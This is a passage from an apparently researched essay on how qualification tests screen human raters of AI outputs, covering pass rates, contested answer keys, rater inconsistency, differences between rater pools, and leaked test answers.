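The sequence moves from general skills to the job itself. The first test contains no AI outputs and could screen people for almost any work with English text. The last is a sample of one of the production tasks. The design resembles the combination of general and specific tests that employers use, but when the jobs differ, it can exclude people who would do one of them well. A candidate with good judgement but a clumsy writing style might fail the first test before ranking any answers.

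Four tests in a row can also be much stricter than any one of them. With a 50% pass rate on each test among all candidates, about 6% would pass all four if the results were unrelated, but half would if the same people passed every test. Touvron and colleagues do not report how many people took or passed the tests, so it is unknown how strict the screening was.

Meta also had experienced content managers review the answers that people wrote. The managers corrected small mistakes and rejected answers that needed major changes, giving written feedback. Several hours of testing per candidate may have been a small part of the cost of a project that used more than a million human-annotated examples. A researcher who needs only a few thousand judgements has much less reason to test candidates for that long.

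### Nine out of ten

Research teams with smaller budgets have used much shorter tests. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta needed people to compare answers from different chat models. They first used platform filters to limit the job to workers in six English-speaking countries with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. They initially required the Masters badge too, but dropped it because workers with the badge cost more and their work was not significantly better.

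To build the test, the researchers generated pairs of answers to 200 questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Four researchers judged the pairs. They kept ten on which all four had picked the same winner, avoiding pairs where a quick glance would show which answer was better. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on more than 85% of the items, with half a point for answering "neither", and explain each choice in writing. The researchers read the explanations and rejected people whose reasons made no sense. They accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants.

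Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested prospective raters with 25 pairs of outputs on which most of the five student authors had agreed. They set no fixed pass mark and chose the 16 people who agreed with the student authors most often. They paid the same rate for the test as for the rating work.

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach to Li and colleagues and chose ten pairs in which the better answer was easy to see. They gave the test to 50 people on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, and hired 16. All of them were native English speakers with a university degree and an approval rate above 99%.

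Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, also recruited graduates on Prolific. They wrote ten test items by hand from their own guidelines, to find people who would understand the rubric and follow it carefully. Candidates had to score more than 80%, and 21 qualified.

| Test | Items | How the researchers chose the items | Pass mark | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Not given | Prompts and answers that they had labelled or ranked themselves | About 75% agreement, and 6 of 7 for writing | About 40 |
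| Touvron and colleagues, third test | 31 | Grading and ranking questions that team members had answered | More than 26 | Not given |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | Pairs that needed careful reading, with four researchers unanimous | More than 85%, and sensible reasons | 29 of 1,000 |
| Dubois and colleagues | 25 | Pairs on which most of five authors agreed | None (kept the top 16) | 16 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10 | Pairs that were easy to tell apart | 9 of 10 | 16 of 50 |
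| Jung and colleagues | 10 | Items written by hand from the guidelines | More than 80% | 21 |

The three ten-item tests had almost the same pass mark, since "more than 80%" and "more than 85%" both require at least nine correct answers out of ten when each answer is marked right or wrong. Yet Li and colleagues admitted 3% of applicants, while Lyu and colleagues admitted 32%. Harder items probably explain part of the difference, but the applicants also came from different places, and only Li and colleagues asked for written reasons.

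Asking applicants for reasons was probably important, because it can make a short test with two options harder to pass by luck. A person who picks answers at random has a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten, so about 11 of 1,000 people guessing would pass. If every applicant had a 60% chance of agreeing with the researchers on each item, about 46 would have passed. Li and colleagues ended up with fewer people than that, so either most applicants did little better than guess or the researchers rejected many after reading their explanations.

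Only 32% of the 50 people who took the easy test passed, which is surprisingly few. If they were all equally good, that pass rate would mean each was right on about 78% of items. That seems low for graduates judging pairs that the researchers considered obvious. Perhaps a minority were careful and the rest were not, in which case an easy test was enough to tell them apart. Or perhaps the pairs were less obvious to the test takers than to the researchers who chose them. "Easy" and "hard" in these papers reflect the researchers' impressions when they picked the items, which may not match the share of test takers who got them right.

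A longer test would have sorted candidates more reliably. A candidate who agrees with the researchers on 80% of such items in the long run has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, and one who agrees on 90% has a 74% chance. If Meta's 31-item test had used equally difficult items, the first candidate would have had a 23% chance of passing it and the second an 81% chance.

Brogden's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a test's strictness could matter here. People who pass a test that admits 2.9% of applicants score on average 2.3 standard deviations above the applicant mean, compared with 1.1 for a test that admits 32%. If both tests had a predictive validity of 0.3, the stricter one would improve later performance by 0.68 standard deviations and the easier one by 0.34. The easier test would need twice the validity to match the stricter one. However, each gain is relative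 to the average applicant, and Lyu and colleagues had already limited their applicants to graduates.

Strict tests also take up a lot of applicants' time. Li and colleagues tested about 34 people for each one they hired, and Lyu and colleagues tested about three. Lyu and colleagues' raters spent an average of three minutes on each comparison and made about 7,000 judgements, which took about 350 hours. At that pace, a ten-item test takes half an hour, so testing 50 people takes 25 hours and testing 1,000 takes 500, which is more than the job itself. Unless the job is very large, a test this strict makes economic sense only if the requester can use it for several jobs.

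Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave raters of AI outputs an easy test and a hard one and then compared their work. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, two people agreed 66% of the time. In the one by Lyu and colleagues, one rater agreed with the majority of three others 67% of the time. Comparing these rates cannot replace such an experiment, because the two studies measured agreement differently and used answers from different models.

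Lyu and colleagues show how much a single group of raters can vary from task to task. They used one test to select raters for eleven kinds of task, from brainstorming to reasoning about tables of figures. Agreement was 74% for the numerical questions, 63% for brainstorming and just under 60%, the lowest, for general questions that came without a source text. The researchers think people apply different standards to open-ended answers. If so, a separate test for each kind of task might not have raised agreement, because there may have been no common standard to test for.

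They also hired experts to write the questions and model answers for three kinds of scientific task, but had the same 16 graduates compare the AI outputs. A rater can pass a test of ten easy pairs by paying attention and still miss a mistake in a summary of several research papers.

Passing a test doesn't guarantee later effort either. Dubois and colleagues found that one of their 16 raters agreed with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, only about half the time, far less than the others. They stopped working with this rater and removed their labels. The rater had been among the best candidates on a 25-item test, so luck on the test or a loss of interest afterward is a more likely explanation than a simple lack of ability.

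### Screening as model judges take over

Screening can also take place during the work. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) recruited people on CloudResearch Connect, another platform for online studies, to write answers to 1,000 instructions, and mixed three screening questions into each batch of 15. One asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", and another how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. The third asked for a recipe with eggs, tomatoes, salt and oil, and any answer passed if it used the ingredients and had at least two steps.

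These questions are easy and not specific to the project, so a requester could use them in almost any writing job. Because they look like the rest of the work, people are less likely to make a special effort on them than on an entry test. However, the researchers discover careless workers only after they have done the batch. The researchers also cannot use three such questions to distinguish an adequate writer from a very good one.

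Researchers now use models for much of their rating. In 2023 Dubois and colleagues could get 1,000 judgements from a mixture of models for $6, about a fiftieth of what people cost. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with one another. A year later, the best automatic method that Lyu and colleagues tried agreed with the majority of three people 69% of the time, compared with 67% for a fourth person. In 2026 Coyne described training on rankings made by a language model as a major new trend, and cited early studies in which it worked at least as well as human feedback.

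Researchers still check model judges against human judgments. For example, Jung and colleagues let a cheap model judge a pair of answers only when it was confident enough, and otherwise passed the pair to a stronger model or left it undecided. They set the confidence level required for all later judgments by comparing the models' choices with human ones, using 500 examples in their experiment on summaries.

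Careless raters can make a good model judge look bad in such a comparison. If a model picks the better answer 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree on 74% of pairs. If the person is right 90% of the time, agreement rises to 82%, although the model is no better. Shared biases can make a model judge look better than it is. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64% of the time, so some of their agreement may have come from a shared preference for longer answers.

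Little has been published on how well these screening methods work. Neither OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT nor Meta's on Llama 2 gives the number of candidates or compares raters' test scores with the quality of their later work, so the pass rates and predictive validity of the two most detailed developer tests are unknown. Coyne finds that developers often explain only partly, or not at all, why they choose and check raters as they do. Most of the developers' papers on rater selection that Coyne could draw on in 2026 dated from 2019 to 2022.

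## Answer keys when the task is a judgement of preference

The advantage of the harder test in the cattle experiment doesn't automatically carry over to people who rate AI outputs. A cow in a picture is either mounting another cow or not, so a wrong answer in that experiment was usually a mistake. Which of two chatbot answers is better may depend on who is judging and which rubric they use. Someone who fails a test made of such pairs may have been careless, but may also want something different from an answer than the test writers do.

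### Two ways for an item to be hard

A requester who measures a pair's difficulty by the share of candidates who match the answer key can't tell whether the pair takes effort or knowledge to judge, or whether careful people disagree about it. Suppose only half of the candidates match the key. One answer may contain an error that people find only if they redo a calculation, in which case a test made of similar pairs measures ability. Or one answer may be brief and the other thorough, and careful people may disagree about which is better. A test full of pairs like that selects people who share the test writers' views.

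Suppose test writers who like short answers write the answer key, and two equally careful raters take the test. The rater who also likes short answers matches the key on 90% of items, and the one who prefers detail matches it on 60%. This would happen if the keyed answer depended on length in three-eighths of the items and each rater made a mistake on one item in ten. On a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight, the first rater would have a 93% chance of passing and the second 17%. If the test writers had preferred detail, the two raters' chances would be swapped.

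Adding items reduces the role of luck, but here it makes the second rater's exclusion more certain. With 50 items and a pass mark of 40, the first rater passes 99% of the time and the second 0.2%.

Such a test can also appear to work because it raises agreement between raters. If a crowd is evenly split between the two tastes, two randomly chosen members will agree on 70% of items. If the test admits only people who like short answers, agreement rises to 82%, although the admitted raters are no more careful than the rest. A requester who replaced an easy test with one containing more contested pairs could see a lower pass rate and higher agreement, and wrongly conclude that the harder test had found better judges.

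Disagreements of this sort are common in preference data. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from error or unclear instructions, and "signal" when it comes from raters' beliefs and experience. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements from two datasets by cause. Raters differed over how much detail they wanted, how an answer should be laid out, what an ambiguous prompt meant and how a model should refuse a request. Programmers disagree in similar ways. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), some judges favoured code that runs quickly on average, while others considered the worst case, and the problem statement hadn't specified either.

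Test writers can try to avoid contested items by keeping only pairs on which several of them agree, as some of the research teams described earlier did. This works less well the more alike the writers are. If half of all careful people would choose each answer, four judges drawn at random would be unanimous on one such pair in eight. Four colleagues who each had a 90% chance of choosing the same side would be unanimous on 66% of them, and nearly all the agreed answers would reflect the team's own taste. A second group of judges, recruited elsewhere, would catch more of these pairs. Using pairs whose two outputs are easy to tell apart, as Lyu and colleagues did, also avoids most contested items, but such a test cannot measure the skill needed to judge difficult pairs.

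### Experts who disagree

Expertise does not remove the problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, and needed reliable human judgements for comparison. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues derived each researcher's preferences from the scores and compared them with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

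Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. For judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, the rise could be chance.

To build their final set of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%. A stricter calculation gave 83% but covered only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Much of the improvement came from choosing which judgements to keep. A qualification test made from these pairs would have a defensible key, but most of the researchers' judgements would not have met the conditions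 for inclusion, and a production task would contain many such cases.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of how much disagreement a test could prevent. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
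| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| They had different expectations, for example of how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

A test of care and knowledge could help with the first two causes, which together account for about a quarter of the disagreements. Clearer proposals might remove another tenth. Disagreements over expectations are partly factual, because a technique will either generalise or not, but nobody knows the answer when writing the test. Disagreements over weightings have no factual answer, even in principle.

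The AI models' results show that a judge can score low by using the wrong criterion. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs, and most of the others were close to chance. Many proposals answered a question, such as how to anticipate a certain kind of attack. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs where both proposals answered the same one. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A human candidate who misread the rubric like this would also fail a test, and an examiner could not tell why from the score alone.

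Experts in other fields agree more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a group of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.43. Specialists were well short of full agreement even in fields where more of the content can be checked. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, compared with 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

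A test can reduce disagreement only to the extent that the disagreement comes from differences between raters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) measures that share in HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors judge AI answers to medical questions against written criteria. About 82% of the variation in disagreement was specific to the individual case, and the identity of the doctor accounted for only a small share, so replacing some of these doctors with others would have changed little. Supplying missing information might do more. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case had gaps that further information could fill, although such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation. Doctors have already passed many exams, however, and the identity of the rater should matter much more in an open marketplace, where some people click at random.

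### Screened raters and a new rubric

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022; published in 2023) is the closest thing to a test of reuse for people who rate machine-written text. The researchers recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. For the qualification test, workers studied examples, then read three documents and judged a summary of each. They gave yes-or-no answers on six criteria, such as whether the summary was grammatical and whether everything in it came from the document. The researchers used their own ratings as the answer key. To qualify, workers could make at most one mistake and also had to pass an attention check.

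Of the 200, 62 failed the attention check and 26 passed the whole test. The 26 were invited to score 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the important information, which took about an hour. The only requirement was to finish, and 12 did. The whole selection process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

Zhang and colleagues next gave the 12 a new task with a different rubric. Workers compared machine-written summaries with a reference summary and scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 completed all 30 sets. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who met the same platform filters but had not taken the test.

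The gap is large and suggests that the benefit of screening carried over from one rubric to another. Both tasks involved summaries, so the test was reused across criteria and scales rather than subjects. The groups also differed in ways other than the test. The eight screened workers had shown twice that they would finish a long job, and each scored every item, while the unscreened workers did about two sets each. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping only the 25 unscreened workers who had spent long enough to read the texts and had done at least three sets. Agreement barely changed, so haste and small workloads do not seem to explain the whole difference.

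Zhang and colleagues also recruited eight people through CloudResearch, a service that vets online workers for researchers. These people had not taken the qualification test, but their agreement on the new task was 0.513, almost as high as that of the group the test had selected. The benefit therefore did not depend on a test about summaries. Both groups may have done well mainly because they contained few careless people. The experiment used only one qualification test, so it cannot show whether a harder or easier one would have worked better.

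High agreement did not mean that the workers were right. Zhang and colleagues compared the screened group's median scores with experts' on 50 questions and reported a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The correlation with experts was 0.08 for vetted CloudResearch workers and 0.83 for GPT-4.

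Those figures are puzzling, because 50 independent questions should give a much narrower interval. The paper's appendix lists the median scores for all 50, and the rank correlation calculated from them is about 0.32, not 0.03. If the questions were independent, its interval would be roughly 0.05 to 0.55. The screened workers' scores may therefore have been weakly correlated with the experts', but either figure is low for workers who agreed so well with one another.

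Some of their shared answers look plainly wrong. One reference summary said that it was rare for a chief executive not to speak to the press. The machine's version was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." When asked whether the information in the machine's sentence could be found in the reference summary, the screened workers and the CloudResearch group both gave a median score of 5, meaning that all of it could. The experts gave it 1. The screened workers did correctly give a low score to another machine-written summary, which said that a woman convicted of trespassing had been "found guilty of killing herself".

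The experts were not a perfect standard either. Their agreement on the 50 questions was 0.52, about the same as the screened workers'. On the earlier task of judging which information was important, three researchers had an alpha of 0.20, while the workers who finished it had 0.40. The workers may have agreed more because they relied on the same simple cues, while the researchers noticed more and weighed it differently from one another, so the higher alpha does not necessarily mean the workers were better judges.

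Zhang and colleagues accept that their process does not guarantee correctness and suggest adding a check for it. Their result favours reusing a test when a requester wants consistent labels, but it gives little reason to think that the labels will be right.

### Whose judgement the key should represent

The standard for a correct answer depends on which of the three roles described earlier the raters have. Coyne calls these roles extension (applying the developer's judgement), evidence (supplying information that the developer lacks) and authority (representing the public). Under extension, the developer may overrule raters whenever they disagree with it. Evidence may concern facts or what a community thinks, and each kind requires different raters.

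The table gives Coyne's advice on choosing raters and applies the distinction to the answer key of a qualification test.

| Role | Whom to choose | What could serve as a key |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | The developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Facts checked independently |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who can tell what others think | For the second group, the results of a survey |
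| Authority | A random or representative sample | Nothing, for the judgement itself |

A single answer can raise several kinds of questions. Coyne treats the correct dose of a medicine as a factual question for knowledgeable raters. Whether it is offensive to repeat words from a popular song depends on community standards. The developer may decide whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because it is the developer's product and the question has no factual answer. For political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, Coyne recommends giving authority to representative raters. Whether a model should refuse to discuss the winner is a question of legitimacy, even though who won is a matter of fact.

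Instructions can leave raters unsure of their role. OpenAI told its early raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, their own views or the public's. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why agreement among raters is often low.

As a remedy, Coyne proposes splitting the work into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. This is a strong argument against using one test for everything, because an agreement test suited to a question about tone would be wrong for one about politics, even if both were about the same chatbot answers. But reading and attention matter in every role, so a short test of them could still serve for all three.

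Even that would need care when the raters are meant to represent the public. If two groups of equal size had pass rates of 60% and 40%, the first would make up 60% of those admitted. The requester would have to recruit more people from the second group or give their answers more weight.

### Unstable preferences

Raters sometimes disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use remembered information, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first rated only "slightly better" were the least consistent, and the researchers left these out when testing models.

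The sample is small, but the result implies a limit on how well any answer key can screen raters. If people have a settled preference and express it with the same probability each time, 68% consistency means they express it 80% of the time. Such a person would fail a test that requires eight correct answers out of ten about a third of the time, even if the key matched their own settled preferences exactly. A high pass mark on subtle pairs would therefore reject many people more or less at random.

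In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Their examples come from two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts. One PRISM rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a harmfulness score of 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded one.

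How often raters score equivalent prompts differently depends on which prompts count as equivalent. In PluriHarms, the scores that a rater gave to two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases, but some of those pairs differed in meaning, and one prompt should have scored higher. Among the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These rates are still high, but they come from only three pairs of prompts.

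Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed ordinary attention checks and were consistent on clear items. They also found that demographics, political views and psychological traits predicted it poorly. A requester would therefore have to repeat some items to find inconsistent raters.

Screening raters for consistency needs no answer key, but it can also change the verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of the gap in scores may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better AI models.

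Repeating items also doesn't identify raters who consistently interpret a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could repeat their own choices perfectly and still disagree with the others. Repeating items within an agreement test would help explain a low score. A candidate who disagrees with the key but repeats the same choices probably has a different standard, while one whose choices change is guessing or has no clear view.

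A rater's judgement may also shift over weeks of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress could change which answers people prefer, for example if the same workers move between labelling disturbing material and comparing chatbot replies. If 40% of judgements came from strained raters who chose a warmly reassuring reply 70% of the time, and the rest from raters who chose it 50% of the time, the recorded preference for that reply would be 58%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make that figure more precise but not bring it back to 50%. Agreement checks might miss the shift, because raters working under the same conditions could all shift in the same direction.

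Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have not measured such an effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers. If the hypothesis is right, a test taken before the work began could not detect the change, however well designed.

### Items with a checkable answer

A test could ask whether an answer contains a false statement or meets each point of a rubric, instead of asking which answer is better. Such questions seem to have right answers, so a harder test might select for ability, as it may have done with the cattle pictures.

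A test of checklist questions might have a firm answer key and still be a poor guide to how someone will judge overall quality. *EuroExec* (2026) provides some support for this. In that study, people ranked AI answers to business decisions by preference, scored them with a rubric and marked whether each met the items on a checklist. Evaluators agreed with each other most on the checklist, but rankings and rubric scores were more closely related to each other than either was to the checklist results.

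Writing down criteria does not always make an answer checkable. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing between two answers picked the correct one 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics generated by an AI model. The pairs were the same kind of material in both cases, so a candidate's test score could depend as much on the rubric as on the candidate. Even the 92% may partly reflect how well a rubric conveys the views behind the key, rather than whether those views are right.

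*JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs that the researchers had deliberately made to differ in quality, so its answer key did not depend on a vote. People who compared two outputs directly preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. When they scored outputs against a rubric instead, their scores favoured the better one 54.2% of the time, not far above chance. Scores on separate criteria apparently failed to capture much of what people noticed when they saw the outputs side by side.

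Clearer wording may not help much either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which clarifying the rubric did not detectably improve AI judges' agreement with human ratings on any of three sets of texts. Human raters might respond differently, but a more detailed rubric won't necessarily bring judgements closer to an outside standard.

The reply works best for the factual parts of rating. Raters can check a date, a quotation or a sum, and a test of whether candidates find planted errors would measure skills useful in many tasks. Its harder items should require more work, such as comparing two paragraphs to find an error. Before using these items, the requester could show experts the evidence and drop any item they still disagreed on.

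Taste is harder to test, but a requester can state the standard in the instructions, for example that raters should prefer the shorter of two equally complete answers. A rater who likes detail can still apply that rule, so a low score means that the rater misunderstood it or did not follow it, provided that "equally complete" is clear. This suits the extension role, where the developer is entitled to set the standard, and it would not exclude the second rater in the earlier example merely for having a different taste.

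Unlike a shared preference for short answers, the ability to apply an unfamiliar rule might also carry over when the rubric changes. A reusable test could give candidates several small, conflicting rubrics and check whether they follow each in turn. Zhang and colleagues found agreement on a new rubric, which is a reason to try this, but their workers' low correlation with experts is a reason to measure correctness separately.

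## New rater pools, leaked answers and chatbot help

Even a test with a sound answer key can select well from one rater pool and badly from another. Suppose it admits 80% of good raters and 10% of poor ones. If 60% of a pool are good raters, then of every 100 people tested, 48 good raters and 4 poor ones pass, so 92% of those admitted are good. In a second pool where only 10% are good raters, 8 good raters and 9 poor ones pass, so 47% of those admitted are good. To find 20 good raters, the requester would have to test about 42 people from the first pool and 250 from the second.

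Passing this test multiplies the odds that someone is a good rater by 8, because it admits 80% of good raters and 10% of poor ones. The odds rise from 1.5 to 12 in the first pool and from 1/9 to 8/9 in the second. To get 92% good raters from the second pool, a requester would need a test that multiplied the odds by 108. If that test still admitted 80% of good raters, it would have to admit fewer than 1% of poor ones. Adding a second test with the same error rates as the first would bring the share of good raters to 88%, provided that the errors on the two tests were independent.

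| Good raters in the pool | Pass rate | Good raters among those admitted | Good raters among those turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 47% | 2% |
| 60% | 52% | 92% | 25% |
| 85% | 70% | 98% | 56% |
| 95% | 77% | 99% | 81% |

An open marketplace can fall near the top of this table. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and AI models could tell whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

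Pools that pass the same platform filters can still differ. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in the summer of 2025, requiring US residence and an approval rate above 98% on both. They suspected 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a chatbot to write answers, compared with 8% of those on Prolific. If we count only the participants they didn't suspect as good, 61% of the people who passed the test described above would be good on Mechanical Turk, and 99% on Prolific.

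If "good" just means careful, a vendor's staff and domain specialists probably belong near the bottom of the table, because someone has usually checked them already. In the last row, a test of carefulness raises the share of good raters by only four points, and four in five of the people it rejects are good raters who failed by chance. Such a pool also varies little in carefulness, and this range restriction lowers the test's predictive validity. The requester would do better to test something on which these people still differ, such as knowledge of the subject or the ability to apply the rubric.

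### Crowds, staff and experts

Several studies have compared how different pools rate the same material, but few had an independent standard of correctness. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups judge 209 pairs of answers from a model made by Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. One group was highly educated internal staff who had gone through several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%. In the rest, one group called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers.

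Yan and colleagues then compared both groups with GPT-4 on 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the groups had disagreed about them. GPT-4 matched the internal staff on 64% of these pairs and the outside raters on 44%. This selection exaggerates the gap. When the two groups agree, GPT-4 matches both or neither, so only their disagreements contribute to the gap. The 20-point gap amounts to 17 of the 85 pairs. If those 85 included every disagreement among the 209 pairs, the gap over the full set would be about 8 points. Yan and colleagues also compare the 64% with the 70% as a sign that AI raters are less consistent with experts than people are, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the 64% comes from the set chosen mainly for disagreement.

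The comparison shows that the pools differed but not which was right, because GPT-4 is only another judge. Training may have taught the staff to favor the same qualities that GPT-4 scores highly, whether or not those qualities make an answer better. People who know more about a subject can also agree less with a model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model judge's scores correlated more closely with those of people who knew the general field than with those of people who knew the exact topic, although agreement on one criterion, the answer's relevance, was higher with the second group.

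Studies of machine translation have a firmer basis, because professional linguists can mark specific errors. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared three pools of raters on English–Russian translations: professional linguists, in-house assessors with certified English but no training as translators, and the annotators of WMT, an annual campaign that evaluates translation systems. It measured all three against the judgement of other linguists from the first pool.

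| Raters | Picked the better translation | Share of the linguists' errors found | Share of marked errors that linguists also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional linguists | 75.3% | 46.8% | 44.3% |
| Assessors, comparing translations | 68.0% | 39.3% | 47.1% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 65.0% | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| Campaign annotators | 42.7% | 12.3% | 61.9% |

The campaign annotators found few errors, but the ones they marked were more likely to be confirmed than those the linguists marked. A qualification test that penalised only false alarms would have ranked the campaign annotators first. They scored below 50% on picking the better translation, probably because people who mark few errors often rate two translations as equal. The linguists lead partly because the standard was set by people with the same training.

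Effort seems to explain much of the difference. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had in-house evaluators repeat the campaign's work under nearly the same procedure. The in-house evaluators spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each translated passage, compared with 34 seconds in the campaign, and marked 3.34 errors per passage instead of 0.65. Their scores also separated eight translation systems into six statistically distinct groups, compared with only two in the campaign.

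Careful raters can still miss problems when they don't know what to look for. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked 94 American adults on Prolific to judge a chatbot's replies to people in distress. One question was whether a reply endorsed the writer's own view of events or of who was to blame. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The lay majority agreed 86% of the time when the trained raters saw no endorsement, so the lay raters were not clicking at random. They also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement, so a test based on which reply people preferred would have missed the problem. The trained raters had some difficulty too, with a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement.

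Crowd workers may also score every criterion on a general impression. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the crowd's scores for summaries barely distinguished the four criteria in the rubric. On consistency, their agreement with experts was worse than chance (alpha of −0.35). A requester could test for this with a summary that reads well but is wrong.

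Specialists also differ from one another in how they score. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one mental-health expert gave 92% of AI replies a score of 2 out of 5 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another used only 3, 4 and 5. Both would presumably pass a test of care and still disagree. Tastes can differ just as much between pools of readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred human prose to text from prompted AI models, while the 516 other readers, all college-educated, tended to think the AI text was better written. Many careful people in either group would fail a test whose answer key came from the other.

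### Leaked answers

Reusing a test also makes it less effective over time, because each new group of test takers can pass on the answers. Those answers become more valuable as the test qualifies people for more jobs. Christoforaki and Ipeirotis (2014), in *STEP*, used simple web searches and found many sites offering solutions to the skill tests of the largest freelance marketplaces of the time.

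Leaked answers do the most harm when good raters are scarce. Suppose a fifth of the poor raters in the first example get the answers and all pass. The test then admits 28% of poor raters instead of 10%. The share of good raters among those admitted falls from 92% to 81% in the pool that is 60% good, and from 47% to 24% in the pool that is 10% good.

Workers have the means to share answers. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe 2016 work by Yin and colleagues that found a robust communication network among Mechanical Turk workers, who told one another about enjoyable or well-paid tasks. This is evidence that news of a job spreads, but it doesn't show how often people pass on test answers. Because workers hear about jobs from each other, the people who take a test are not a random sample of the site, and the pass rate can change when a different group hears about the job.

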